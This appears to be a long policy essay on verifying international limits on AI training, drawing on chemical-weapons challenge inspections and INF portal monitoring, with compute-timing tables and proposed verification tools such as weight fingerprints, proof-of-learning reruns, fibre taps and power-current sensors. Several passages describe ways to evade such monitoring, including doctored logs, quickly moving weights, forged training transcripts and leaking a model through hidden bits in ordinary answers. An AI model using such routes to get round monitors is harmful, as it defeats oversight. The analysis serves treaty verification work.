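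The British results were reassuring about protecting secrets, since no building proved too sensitive to allow inspectors some access. The hosts did best when they were open about everything that was not sensitive, because this made the inspectors more willing to trust them about the rest. They also learned that an official who did not know an answer should find out rather than guess, because a wrong answer could look like a lie. Tucker reports that the opening briefings at American military sites were among the worst in any exercise, because the hosts tended to say as little as possible.

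The evidence on whether inspectors find violations is thinner and less encouraging. The British advice to inspectors was to go straight to the places of concern, follow paper trails and look for anomalies, since it is "easy to miss important clues". It includes no figure for how often inspectors found something hidden. To measure that, an organiser would have to plant mock evidence at only some sites and send in inspectors who did not know which ones.

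The trials had also involved teams of only about ten people. Participants in Tucker's workshop therefore tried to work out what thirty inspectors could accomplish in 84 hours at a chemical complex of 700 acres, or nearly three square kilometres.

Sampling turned out to be a serious limit. The laboratory takes four to six hours to set up, and the team has to take samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends to get results before it leaves. That leaves the first 36 hours for choosing where to look. The Secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyse at most two samples of soil or surface wipes, two or three of liquids and one or two of waste water, so no more than seven from the whole complex.

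Inspectors may also learn very little from the results. To protect trade secrets, the OPCW requires software that hides part of each analysis. At the strictest of the software's five settings, the instrument shows only whether the sample contains a chemical from the treaty's most restricted list. The chemist cannot see which chemical it is, or even whether the instrument is working properly. The experts proposed letting the host watch the complete analysis instead.

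Other weaknesses were more mundane. In a practice inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard. At a commercial chemical plant, the inspection coincided with a shift change and dozens of vehicles left at once, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. The OPCW expected inspectors to audit production records but did not recruit experts in forensic computing.

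Some of this may have improved since 2002. The OPCW has rehearsed the whole procedure at least once, from the request and a special council session to the final report, and its 2025 exercise in Slovakia used live agents. These exercises show that the organisation can carry out the steps, but not how often it would catch a government that had five days to prepare.

Workshop participants thought that inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions but might find a pattern of oddities that strongly suggested a violation. Such a pattern could persuade an expert, but the accused government could still announce that inspectors had found no weapons. The rehearsals therefore weaken the argument about secrets, at least for a host that prepares, and strengthen the argument about clean results.

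### An accuser's calculation

A clean inspection should lower suspicion, but the right amount depends on how good the inspectors are. Let *p* be the chance that the suspect is guilty before the inspection, and *d* the chance that inspectors find the violation if there is one. Assume that they never find a violation at an innocent site. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance of guilt after a clean result:

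p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose an accuser is 80 percent sure that a state is cheating, and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding a violation if there is one. If they find nothing, the probability that the state is cheating falls only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67 percent.

| Suspicion before | After a clean result, 20% detection | 50% detection | 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
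| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 44% |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | 79% |

The trouble is that newspapers and parliaments may treat every number in this table as zero. To see how that affects the decision, suppose that exposing a violation is worth 10 points to the accuser, and that making any request costs 1 point in damaged relations and revealed intelligence. Let *C* be the harm done when a guilty state receives a clean report. The expected value of asking, compared with doing nothing, is

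10pd − Cp(1 − d) − 1

Suspicion stays at 80 percent in the next table. In the first row, the public takes a clean result as proof of innocence, so *C* is 8. In the second, the public understands that inspectors can miss things, so *C* is 2. In the third, requests are also so routine that making one has no downside.

| Situation | 20% detection | 50% detection | 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result taken as innocence | −4.5 | −0.2 | +4.1 |
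| Clean result understood correctly | −0.7 | +2.2 | +5.1 |
| The same, with routine requests | +0.3 | +3.2 | +6.1 |

In the first situation, requesting an inspection makes sense only if inspectors have at least a 51 percent chance of success. In the second, the chance must be at least 27 percent. The searches in Syria since 2025 suggest a chance of roughly one in five per site, which would justify a request only in the third situation.

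The points in the example are invented, and it leaves out two things that favour asking. An inspection can reassure everyone about an innocent state, and a guilty state may refuse entry, which would usually help the accuser. The example also leaves out deterrence, because all 193 members benefit if one government's request makes cheating riskier everywhere, while the accuser alone bears the burden of asking. Each government can therefore sensibly prefer that another one go first, which may matter more than any of the numbers.

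### Proposals to make requests ordinary

The simplest remedy needs no new agreement. Asada suggests that a member request an inspection of a friendly state over some technical question about compliance, just to make later requests easier. The treaty allows an inspection to resolve "any questions concerning possible non-compliance", which seems broad enough to cover this, though he admits that others might consider the request irregular.

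Tucker's experts, who thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy, also discussed making a request simply to test the procedure. They expected many members to oppose a lower threshold for requests. The OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections in 2002, so each one would have meant fewer routine visits. The experts suggested a contingency fund. A friendly inspection would test the flights, visas and perimeter rules, but it would be less likely to make a request against an enemy seem friendly.

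India objects to routine challenges. It argued in 2000 that nobody could seriously want "entering another's house" to become a casual and repetitive activity, and that regular use would invite abuse. China and other developing countries hold that consultation should come first. The treaty's wording does not support this view, but Asada sees some legitimacy in their concern. Inspectors would visit their factories, and few of these countries have the satellites and spies to choose targets of their own.

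A second group of proposals would let states request inspections without alleging a breach. In 1989 Britain, building on West German papers, proposed "ad hoc inspections", which any member could have requested at any civil or military site. Developing countries rejected this as too similar to a challenge inspection, and they did not want more visits to their industries. Part of the idea survived in the routine inspections of general chemical plants. South Africa returned to it in 2000, proposing a purely technical inspection between the routine and challenge kinds. Its delegate explained that requesting a challenge inspection amounts to saying "I am pretty sure you are cheating", whereas requesting the new kind would mean only that someone was unsure what was going on.

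The inspectorate could also start the process itself, as the IAEA does with complementary access. No government would then have to accuse another, so there would be no obvious target for retaliation and less damage to relations between states. Asada considers a protocol of this kind for chemical weapons but doubts that members would accept it, because they already host industrial inspections every year and would get nothing in return for accepting more.

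The Secretariat would also face the hostility that governments now face. Syria and Russia attacked its methods at length after it reported on the Douma attack, and Trapp warns that such disputes force it to defend its technical work against governments with a strong interest in the result. North Korea treated the request for a special inspection as a hostile act and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though the request came from the IAEA's director rather than a government.

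Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could instead delete the requirement to state a concern about non-compliance, as European governments did for military inspections in the 1994 Vienna Document. But this would require a formal amendment to the Convention, whereas the Vienna Document is a political agreement that its members can revise fairly easily. The European governments also made their change after years of regular inspections had made stating a concern a formality.

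## How far an AI training run gets before inspectors enter

Suppose a government has located a suspicious data center, believes someone inside is training a prohibited AI model, and requests an inspection without hesitation. How far the training gets before inspectors enter then depends on the treaty's deadlines and the number of chips in the building.

### The time a run takes to reach a limit

One draft treaty would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. A run reaches such a limit in

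time = limit ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Chips working on the same model spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so their utilisation, the fraction of their rated speed they achieve, is well below 100 percent. At 40 percent utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
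|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes, in theory | 2.9 days |

Forty percent is realistic while everything is working. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), an experiment with small language models, reports 39 to 42 percent on Nvidia's GH200, which contains a chip of the same generation as the H100.

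Over a whole run the average is lower, because chips fail and engineers have to restart the job. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give unusually complete timings for a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. The model has 32 billion parameters, and its main training stage used 5.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually estimate the computation as six operations per parameter per token:

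6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The institute's training run used slightly more compute than the draft treaty allows. At 40 percent utilisation, the run should have taken about 30,900 chip-days by the formula. It took 40,700, about a third more, using 512 H100s for 9.5 days and 1,024 for another 35. Utilisation was 41 percent while the chips were running, but averaged about 30 percent once interruptions are included. At 30 percent, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take 39 days on 1,000 chips, 3.9 days on 10,000 and 9 hours on 100,000.

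The shortest times in the table are also too optimistic because training steps must run one after another, each starting from the parameters that the previous step adjusted. Olmo 3 processed about 8 million tokens per step, so it needed nearly 700,000 steps of five or six seconds each. Finishing on 100,000 chips in the time the formula gives would require each step to take about 0.04 seconds.

Larger steps help up to a point. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that took roughly 139,000 steps, with 100 million tokens per step at first and 134 million later. On 100,000 chips, each step would still have only a quarter of a second. A violator with that many chips would therefore probably need more than seven hours, perhaps a day.

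### How much is finished at entry

The next table assumes that the run starts when the request is made and operates at 40 percent utilisation. It covers three delays: the 24 hours' notice that the IAEA normally gives for complementary access, the 108 hours that a host may keep chemical weapons inspectors waiting after they land, and the six days allowed for test-ban inspectors to reach the country.

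| Limit | H100-equivalents | Finished after 24 hours | After 108 hours | After 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 3% | 15% | 21% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 | 34% | All, since hour 70 | All |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100,000 | All, since hour 7 | All | All |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 3% | 15% | 21% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000,000 | 34% | All, since hour 70 | All |

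A large enough cluster can finish a training run before inspectors enter, and the longer the delay, the smaller that cluster can be. Reaching a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100-equivalents in 24 hours, 6,500 in 108 hours or 4,900 in six days. These clusters are small by current standards. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped AI processors worth 2 million H100-equivalents, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. A third of 1 percent of those shipments would be enough to finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 108 hours.

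With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a violator would need a cluster a hundred times larger to finish in the same time. Finishing within 108 hours would take 650,000 H100-equivalents, which only the very largest data centers have. Inspectors on the chemical treaty's timetable could therefore interrupt most runs at the higher limit, but would arrive too late to interrupt most serious attempts at the lower one.

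The table understates how far a run could get before inspectors enter. The 108 hours do not include the notice period or the flight, and test-ban inspectors may need up to three more days after landing before they start work. Governments also seldom notice a violation on its first day. If a 10²⁶ run on 100,000 chips has been going for ten days when the request arrives, it will be 38 percent complete after another 24 hours, 50 percent after 108 hours and 55 percent after six days. Cutting the access time from six days to one would reduce the completed share by 17 percentage points, half of the 34 percent completed before the request.

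Inspectors do not stop a training run simply by entering the site. Developers save a copy of the model at regular intervals so they can resume after a failure. Sirovatka and colleagues built their system to restart quickly, with an alarm that goes off if no training step finishes within three minutes. An operator could use a saved copy to continue the run after the inspectors leave, or in another building. To prevent the violation, inspectors would need the power to keep the chips switched off and secure the saved copies, which goes well beyond a right to observe the site.

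A model can also be useful if its training stops early. Ettinger and colleagues planned to train their largest model on 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion, 93 percent of the way. It still outperformed every other model of its size whose developers had published all their data and code. A violator who learned on Monday that inspectors would enter on Friday could likewise stop early.

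### How long current runs last

The leading developers train for months, mainly because they use additional chips to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner. The table gives the total length of five runs. The first four figures come from Epoch AI, and the fifth is for the main stage of Olmo 3. The last column shows when each run passed 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated by assuming a steady pace for the first four.

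| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Length | Passed 10²⁴ FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days | 4.5 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days | 2.3 days |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days | 6 hours |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 days | 49 days |
| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | Late 2025 | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 44.5 days | 42 days |

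The length of a training run is a poor guide to how much computation it uses. Grok 3 used about 130 times as much computation as EXAONE 4.0, but its training took six weeks less. Assuming 40 percent utilisation, LG would have needed the equivalent of about 600 H100s to train EXAONE 4.0, and xAI about 114,000 to train Grok 3.

If inspectors had entered 108 hours after each run began, GPT-4 would have been just reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, while Grok 3 would have passed that level more than four days earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have entered about three weeks before Grok 3 reached the limit, which took about 26 days. Epoch AI counts Grok 3 as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest known run in its data is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown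 roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

Frontier training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that, on the current trend, they will reach a ceiling of about nine months around 2027, though the date could plausibly fall anywhere from 2025 to 2029. Beyond nine months, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and methods. Longer runs help inspectors, since six days is only 2 percent of a nine-month run.

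These figures describe companies that train openly. A government hiding a prohibited run would have good reason to train a smaller model on more chips and finish in days, even if the model was somewhat worse. Each additional week would give foreign intelligence services and the government's own staff another chance to expose the run. The commercial averages therefore probably overstate how much time inspectors would have.

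### The later stages

The runs above are mostly pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large, general collection. Several shorter stages follow. Midtraining uses less data, of higher quality, and long-context training teaches the model to handle long documents. Post-training then makes the model a usable assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on good example answers and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it according to how well it did.

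*EngGPT2* (2026) gives timings for a smaller project on Nvidia's older A100 chips, which can be set beside those for Olmo 3.

| Stage | Olmo 3 32B | EngGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44.5 days on 512 to 1,024 chips | 23 days on up to 512 chips |
| Midtraining | 1.5 days | 7 days on 64 chips |
| Long-context training | 1 day | 20 hours |
| Post-training | 9 days | 10 days on 16 to 64 chips |

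Post-training takes a long time relative to the computation it uses. In *EngGPT2*, it accounts for under 2 percent of the chip-hours but roughly a quarter of the total time. Much of the delay comes from trial and error. The Olmo team tried four fine-tuning settings at once, then spent half a day comparing the results. It also lost at least one of its five days of reinforcement learning to technical faults.

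A violator with 10,000 chips might finish pretraining in three days but then need another week or more before the model was much use. Inspectors who entered on day five could still find work in progress, unless the violator had moved it to another building. The later stages can run on far fewer chips. The final stage of *EngGPT2* fits on 64, which is eight ordinary servers. After the first release of Olmo 3, the institute improved the model with 21 more days of reinforcement learning on only 224 chips.

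A project that skips pretraining takes even less time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a system for Indian languages that was built from an existing model. Its developers recorded their chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, which compute at about the same speed as H100s. The main phase of continued pretraining took about 25,000 chip-hours, fine-tuning took 17,000 and the final reinforcement learning run took 763. All the recorded stages total about 53,000 chip-hours. If the work could be spread evenly over 1,000 chips, it would take a little over two days, including 46 minutes for the final reinforcement learning run. The record excludes failed attempts and experiments, so the whole project took longer.

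Even so, 53,000 chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation is less than 10²³ FLOP, under a tenth of the draft treaty's limit. A project like this would break such a limit only if the rule also counted the computation someone else had used to train the starting model. For models that anyone can download, that earlier training may have happened in another country, years before the treaty.

### More efficient methods

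Developers also need less computation each year to reach the same performance. Epoch AI estimates the improvement at about threefold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. If that continues, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now will need a third as much next year and a ninth the year after. On 1,000 H100-equivalents, training time would fall from 29 days to 10 and then to just over 3, so within two years a violator could finish inside the chemical treaty's 108 hours.

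Single advances can be much larger than the average. Magic, an American AI developer, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the best Chinese open models, with about one-fiftieth of the computation. It measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen. The reduction ranged from about 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematical problems.

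Magic trained a model with about half as much computation as OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which implies roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That would take four and a half days on 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 11 hours on 10,000. The run was far below the draft limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would find no violation. The company then did a run about ten times larger, close to the limit, and the resulting model outperformed every open pretrained model the company tested.

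Governments could respond by lowering the limit as methods improve, but that makes the inspectors' job harder. With a limit of 10²³ FLOP, a violator needs only about 650 chips to finish within 108 hours, and these fit easily in an ordinary office building. Keeping the limit fixed avoids this problem but allows increasingly capable models.

### What inspectors could see on arrival

Data centers are among the hardest sites to disguise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features visible from above: very large halls with flat roofs, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling fans. An operator could not remove or hide any of these in a week. Satellite images do not show the chips, so the main value of an inspection is that people can go inside and count them.

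| Evidence | What it could show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power supply, cooling | The most computing the site could support | Years |
| Chips | Their number and type, and so their top speed | Days, if the host removes them |
| Cabling between chips | Whether they could train one large model together | Days |
| Running jobs | What the chips are computing now | Until someone stops them |
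| Logs | What ran, when and on how many chips | Until someone deletes or alters them |
| Model weights | That a model exists, and its size | Minutes, once someone decides to move or delete them |
| Staff | What they worked on | Years, if they are willing to talk |

Chips are portable, but moving thousands of them takes time. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes in total. Clearing them out in 108 hours would mean removing one server every five minutes around the clock, which several crews could manage. For 100,000 chips, the pace would be one server every 30 seconds, and inspectors would still find empty racks connected to a very large power supply.

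Inspectors can use the number and type of chips to calculate the shortest time in which the site could have reached the limit. They can learn a little more from the cabling, because training needs fast connections for all the chips to exchange their adjustments at every step, whereas chips answering users' questions can work in small separate groups. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest basing a treaty rule on this difference. For example, a treaty could require groups of 128 chips to have fast connections within the group and very slow ones to the outside, which could carry text but not support efficient joint training. Inspectors could check compliance by looking at the hardware.

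An operator can end a training run with one command, and the chips keep no physical residue for an inspector to sample. Logs record what ran, but they are ordinary files that can be altered. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names doctored logs as an obvious way to defeat a data center inspection.

The model's weights, or parameters, are the most valuable evidence and the easiest to remove. The model that Sirovatka and colleagues trained has 400 billion of them. At two bytes each, they make an 800-gigabyte file, which fits on one disk. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is slow for a data center, can transfer the file elsewhere in 11 minutes. If inspectors find the file, they can work out how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens its developers trained it on, and the amount of computation depends on both. They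 also cannot know how many other copies exist, and seizing one copy does not reduce what a state has in the way that seizing a stock of nerve agent does.

A host can also leave the chips idle until the inspectors go. At two dollars per chip-hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues use, idling 10,000 chips for the chemical treaty's full 84 hours of inspection costs about $1.7 million in lost computing, a small sum for a government. Inspectors might find an idle data center odd, but the owner could blame maintenance, and a treaty that bans certain training runs does not require anyone to use their chips.

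Under managed access rules like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host could cover its computers or log them off. Inspectors would then depend on staff interviews and on records held outside the building, such as the electricity company's meter readings. Wasil and colleagues think that good measurements of a site's electricity use could give a rough estimate of its total computation, but could not reliably show how much a single run among many used.

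### Checking sites and checking workloads

Whether fast access is useful depends heavily on what the treaty prohibits. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorised data centers from unauthorised training runs, and Scher and Thiergart similarly treat locating chips and verifying what the chips compute as different goals.

Short-notice inspections are well suited to finding undeclared chips. If a treaty obliged states to declare every cluster above a certain size, an undeclared one would be a violation whatever it was computing, so inspectors would not have to understand its programs. They would need to enter before the host could remove the hardware. For a cluster of 10,000 chips or more, a deadline of a day or two would probably be short enough. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention's slower timetable might work if someone watched the exits from the start. Scher and Thiergart think governments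 could begin physical inspections of this kind immediately, with inspectors who count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

The main difficulty would be choosing the right building, as it was in Syria. Satellite analysts are most confident about sites that draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller ones may sit in existing buildings with no distinctive features. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the cooling, 10,000 chips draw only 14 megawatts. A state could also divide a run among several small sites, and Scher and Thiergart consider 5,000 chips per site plausible. Twenty such sites could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month if the connections between them slowed training only slightly. Inspecting one of them would interrupt a twentieth of the work.

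At a declared site, inspectors expect to see thousands of chips, and most of what the chips do is lawful. Inspectors need to find out what the chips computed last month, and arriving sooner does not help with that. Even if they entered within the hour, while the prohibited job was still running, they would have to distinguish it from the lawful ones. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside signs such as power consumption would be enough to identify the job if a government were trying to disguise it. Access to the code would help, but the code is what the host most wants to protect.

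Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspections could probably detect prohibited runs only if the chips recorded their own activity, and today's chips were not built to keep records that an adversary could trust. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules about data center computation if they adopted them today, but probably could after about five years of serious work on the technology.

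A prohibited training run can be hard to rule out because it may use only a small share of a data center's computation. At 40 percent utilisation, a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents performs about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes up 0.8 percent of its annual output. With 100,000 chips, the share is 0.08 percent. To rule out one prohibited run of this size at the smaller site, inspectors would need a reliable account of more than 99 percent of its computation that year.

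## Records and permanent monitors that would let a late inspection find a finished run

A complete record of a training run has to be made while the chips are working, in a form the operator cannot alter later without leaving a trace. With such a tamper-evident record, an inspector who arrives a month after the run has ended can still establish what happened, so a few days' delay at the gate matters much less. Arms control has a partial precedent for using continuous monitoring instead of short-notice inspection, at two missile factories.

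### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, but the plant at Votkinsk that had assembled it went on making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The clearest difference was inside, where, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres.

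The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate, day and night, for up to 13 years. The first 24 arrived on 2 July 1988. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors took up their posts at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

The host had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile before it reached the main gate. Inspectors could weigh and measure every departing vehicle, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold one. If a railcar held a missile, they could measure the canister and take an image of its contents, and eight times a year they could look inside an open canister. Sensors covered the other exits, which were limited to two, and aircraft could land inside the fence only in an emergency, according to the treaty's inspection protocol on the Federation of American Scientists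 website.

The inspectors could not enter the plant, so they could not see directly what its workers were building, and they learned nothing about any other factory. This was good enough for a ban on missiles, since a missile is of little use until it leaves the factory. But an AI model can be useful without leaving the building where it was trained, and it can also be carried out on a disk, which a guard who checks only large vehicles would miss.

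Even at Votkinsk the equipment was late. The Americans finished installing their X-ray system, CargoScan, in January 1990, but Soviet officials disputed whether it was ready for use. On 9 March they announced that more railcars would leave without a scan, and two did so that day, after inspectors had examined them by hand. The inspectors could not stop the two railcars, but they knew exactly which ones they had failed to scan. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and the system was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists account. Until then, for the first 21 months, the inspectors had relied on manual measurements and opened canisters.

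When INF inspections ended in 2001, monitors left Magna but stayed at Votkinsk under START I, a treaty on long-range weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*.

### Why random visits miss short runs

Keeping thirty people at every large data center would be expensive, and random checks look like a cheaper alternative. Suppose that on any given day there is a chance *p* of a check, and that a check always recognises a prohibited run in progress. Over a run of *n* days, the chance of catching it is

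1 − (1 − p)^n

| Length of run | 1% chance of a check each day | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 days | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| 29 days | 25% | 77% | 99.8% |
| 90 days | 60% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A 5 percent daily chance of inspection would almost certainly catch a run as long as Grok 3's, which took 90 days. It would usually miss a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents, which takes about three days. To catch that run with 95 percent probability, inspectors would need a 63 percent chance of checking on any given day, which would be close to a permanent presence.

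Stored records remove this difficulty because inspectors can sample them after the run ends. In the formula, *p* becomes the share of records that are false, and *n* the number that inspectors check, which they can raise as far as their resources allow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator that misreports 0.1 percent of its records. With 3,200 random checks, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 percent.

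A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 0.8 percent of a year's computation at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the records cover that computation evenly, inspectors who check about 370 of them at random have a 95 percent chance of checking at least one from the run. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would need to check about 3,700. Both figures assume that inspectors can recognise a false record, and most of the technical difficulty lies in doing that.

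### Fingerprints of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to make the chips themselves produce the records. It relies on hashes, short numbers that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file, so it serves as a fingerprint. The procedure has four steps:

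1. From time to time, the chip's built-in software takes a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory and stores it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, detailed enough to show how the run produced those weights.
3. Inspectors later read the stored fingerprints from a random selection of chips.
4. For each one, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to weights with the same fingerprint.

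A fingerprint that matches no transcript is evidence of undeclared work. If a transcript does match, inspectors can add up the run's computation and compare it with the treaty's limit.

Shavit's calculations assume that a chip takes only one fingerprint about every ten days, so the expected total depends on the chip-days used. Speed alone therefore doesn't hide a run from this method. A 29-day run on 1,000 chips and a seven-hour run on 100,000 chips, if the latter were feasible, would each use about 29,000 chip-days and leave about 2,900 fingerprints. The slower run would leave about three on each chip. The faster one would leave none on 97 percent of its chips, but an inspector who read 104 of them at random would still have a 95 percent chance of finding a fingerprint. A small run can still be hidden, since one of 10²² FLOP would leave only about 29 fingerprints.

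The transcripts reveal nearly everything about a model, unlike the fingerprints, which reveal nothing. The method also needs chips whose built-in software the owner cannot replace. Training on older chips would go unrecorded, so Shavit's plan includes monitoring the chip supply chain to stop anyone from accumulating a large number of untracked chips.

### Repeating part of the work

A developer could fake a transcript, so inspectors need to test it. They pick a stretch of the run at random, load the saved version of the model from the start of that stretch, train it on the declared data and check whether they arrive at the next saved version. Repeating 1 percent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run takes only 290 chip-days, or seven hours on 1,000 chips. If a tenth of the stretches are false, 30 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

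Researchers have broken the original version of this test, known as proof-of-learning. Some forged training data that led from one chosen version of a model to another when the training was repeated. Others showed that a developer who falsifies only a modest share of the transcript will probably escape detection, because inspectors can repeat only a small part of it. A later design defeated all the attacks published by then, but that does not guarantee it would withstand an intelligence service.

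Repeating a run exactly is also difficult, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. An honest rerun can therefore give a slightly different result, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance, which a cheat can exploit. Cankaya and colleagues report progress on this problem for models answering questions. With the same hardware, software and grouping of requests, the output can already be identical to the last digit, and in April 2026 DeepSeek described software that achieves this for one of its largest models.

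The inspectors' computers would have to handle the developer's weights, data and code, some of the most valuable secrets a company or an army has. Scher and Thiergart therefore envisage a data center that both sides trust not to leak, and admit that this is "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists building such facilities among the tasks still to be done. Harack and colleagues also include a shared facility in their scheme.

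Repeating declared work cannot reveal work that the operator left out of the declaration. For that, inspectors have to add up the chip-hours of all declared work and check that the chips had too few hours left for a violation, a method called compute accounting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simple commercial version, in which auditors use a cloud company's allocation logs and bills to total the computation it sold to each customer. The audit exposes customers' spending but not their models, and it needs no new chips. Customers could split their work among several companies, so the companies would have to share information. More seriously, a government hiding its own training run could write the bills itself.

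### Taps on the cables

Most of what leaves a data center travels through optical fibre, and Cankaya and colleagues have designed a fibre monitor similar to the Votkinsk gate. A device on every external link fingerprints the traffic in both directions and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the original data. Inspectors can later challenge any fingerprint, and the operator must then send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and compares the results.

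Each side can check the device without trusting the other's electronics. A passive splitter on the inspectors' cable gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that they receive only fingerprints. To stop the operator from smuggling out messages, the device overwrites unneeded fields in the data packets and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

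The taps make it difficult to get a finished model out of the building, but they do not prevent a secret training run. The operator could also still leak the model by hiding a little information in ordinary answers to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to carry away a terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and reproducing the answers exactly would reduce the leak. The design also assumes that guards prevent anyone from walking out with a disk or installing a hidden radio.

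As of June 2026, nobody had built the complete device. The designers' software simulation handled 39 megabits a second. A single cable at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built some of the parts at full speed, and the designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

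Taps inside the building could intercept the data that chips exchange during training, which would monitor the run much more directly. Baker and colleagues think that some versions could work with existing chips, but that the strongest would need new hardware around the chips.

### A clamp on the power cable

An AI chip draws current in a different pattern when it is training a model than when it is answering requests. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used this difference to look for hidden training on a single Nvidia H200. He clamped a sensor around the chip's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. His software learned only the patterns of permitted work (answering requests and standing idle) and raised an alarm at anything else. In a day of test recordings, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among the permitted work, the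 shortest lasting five seconds, with a median delay of three seconds.

Earlier programs for detecting training learned from examples of it, which made them easier to fool. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's program recognised training with 97 percent accuracy but detected only 48 to 88 percent of training disguised in one particular way, until they added a second test.

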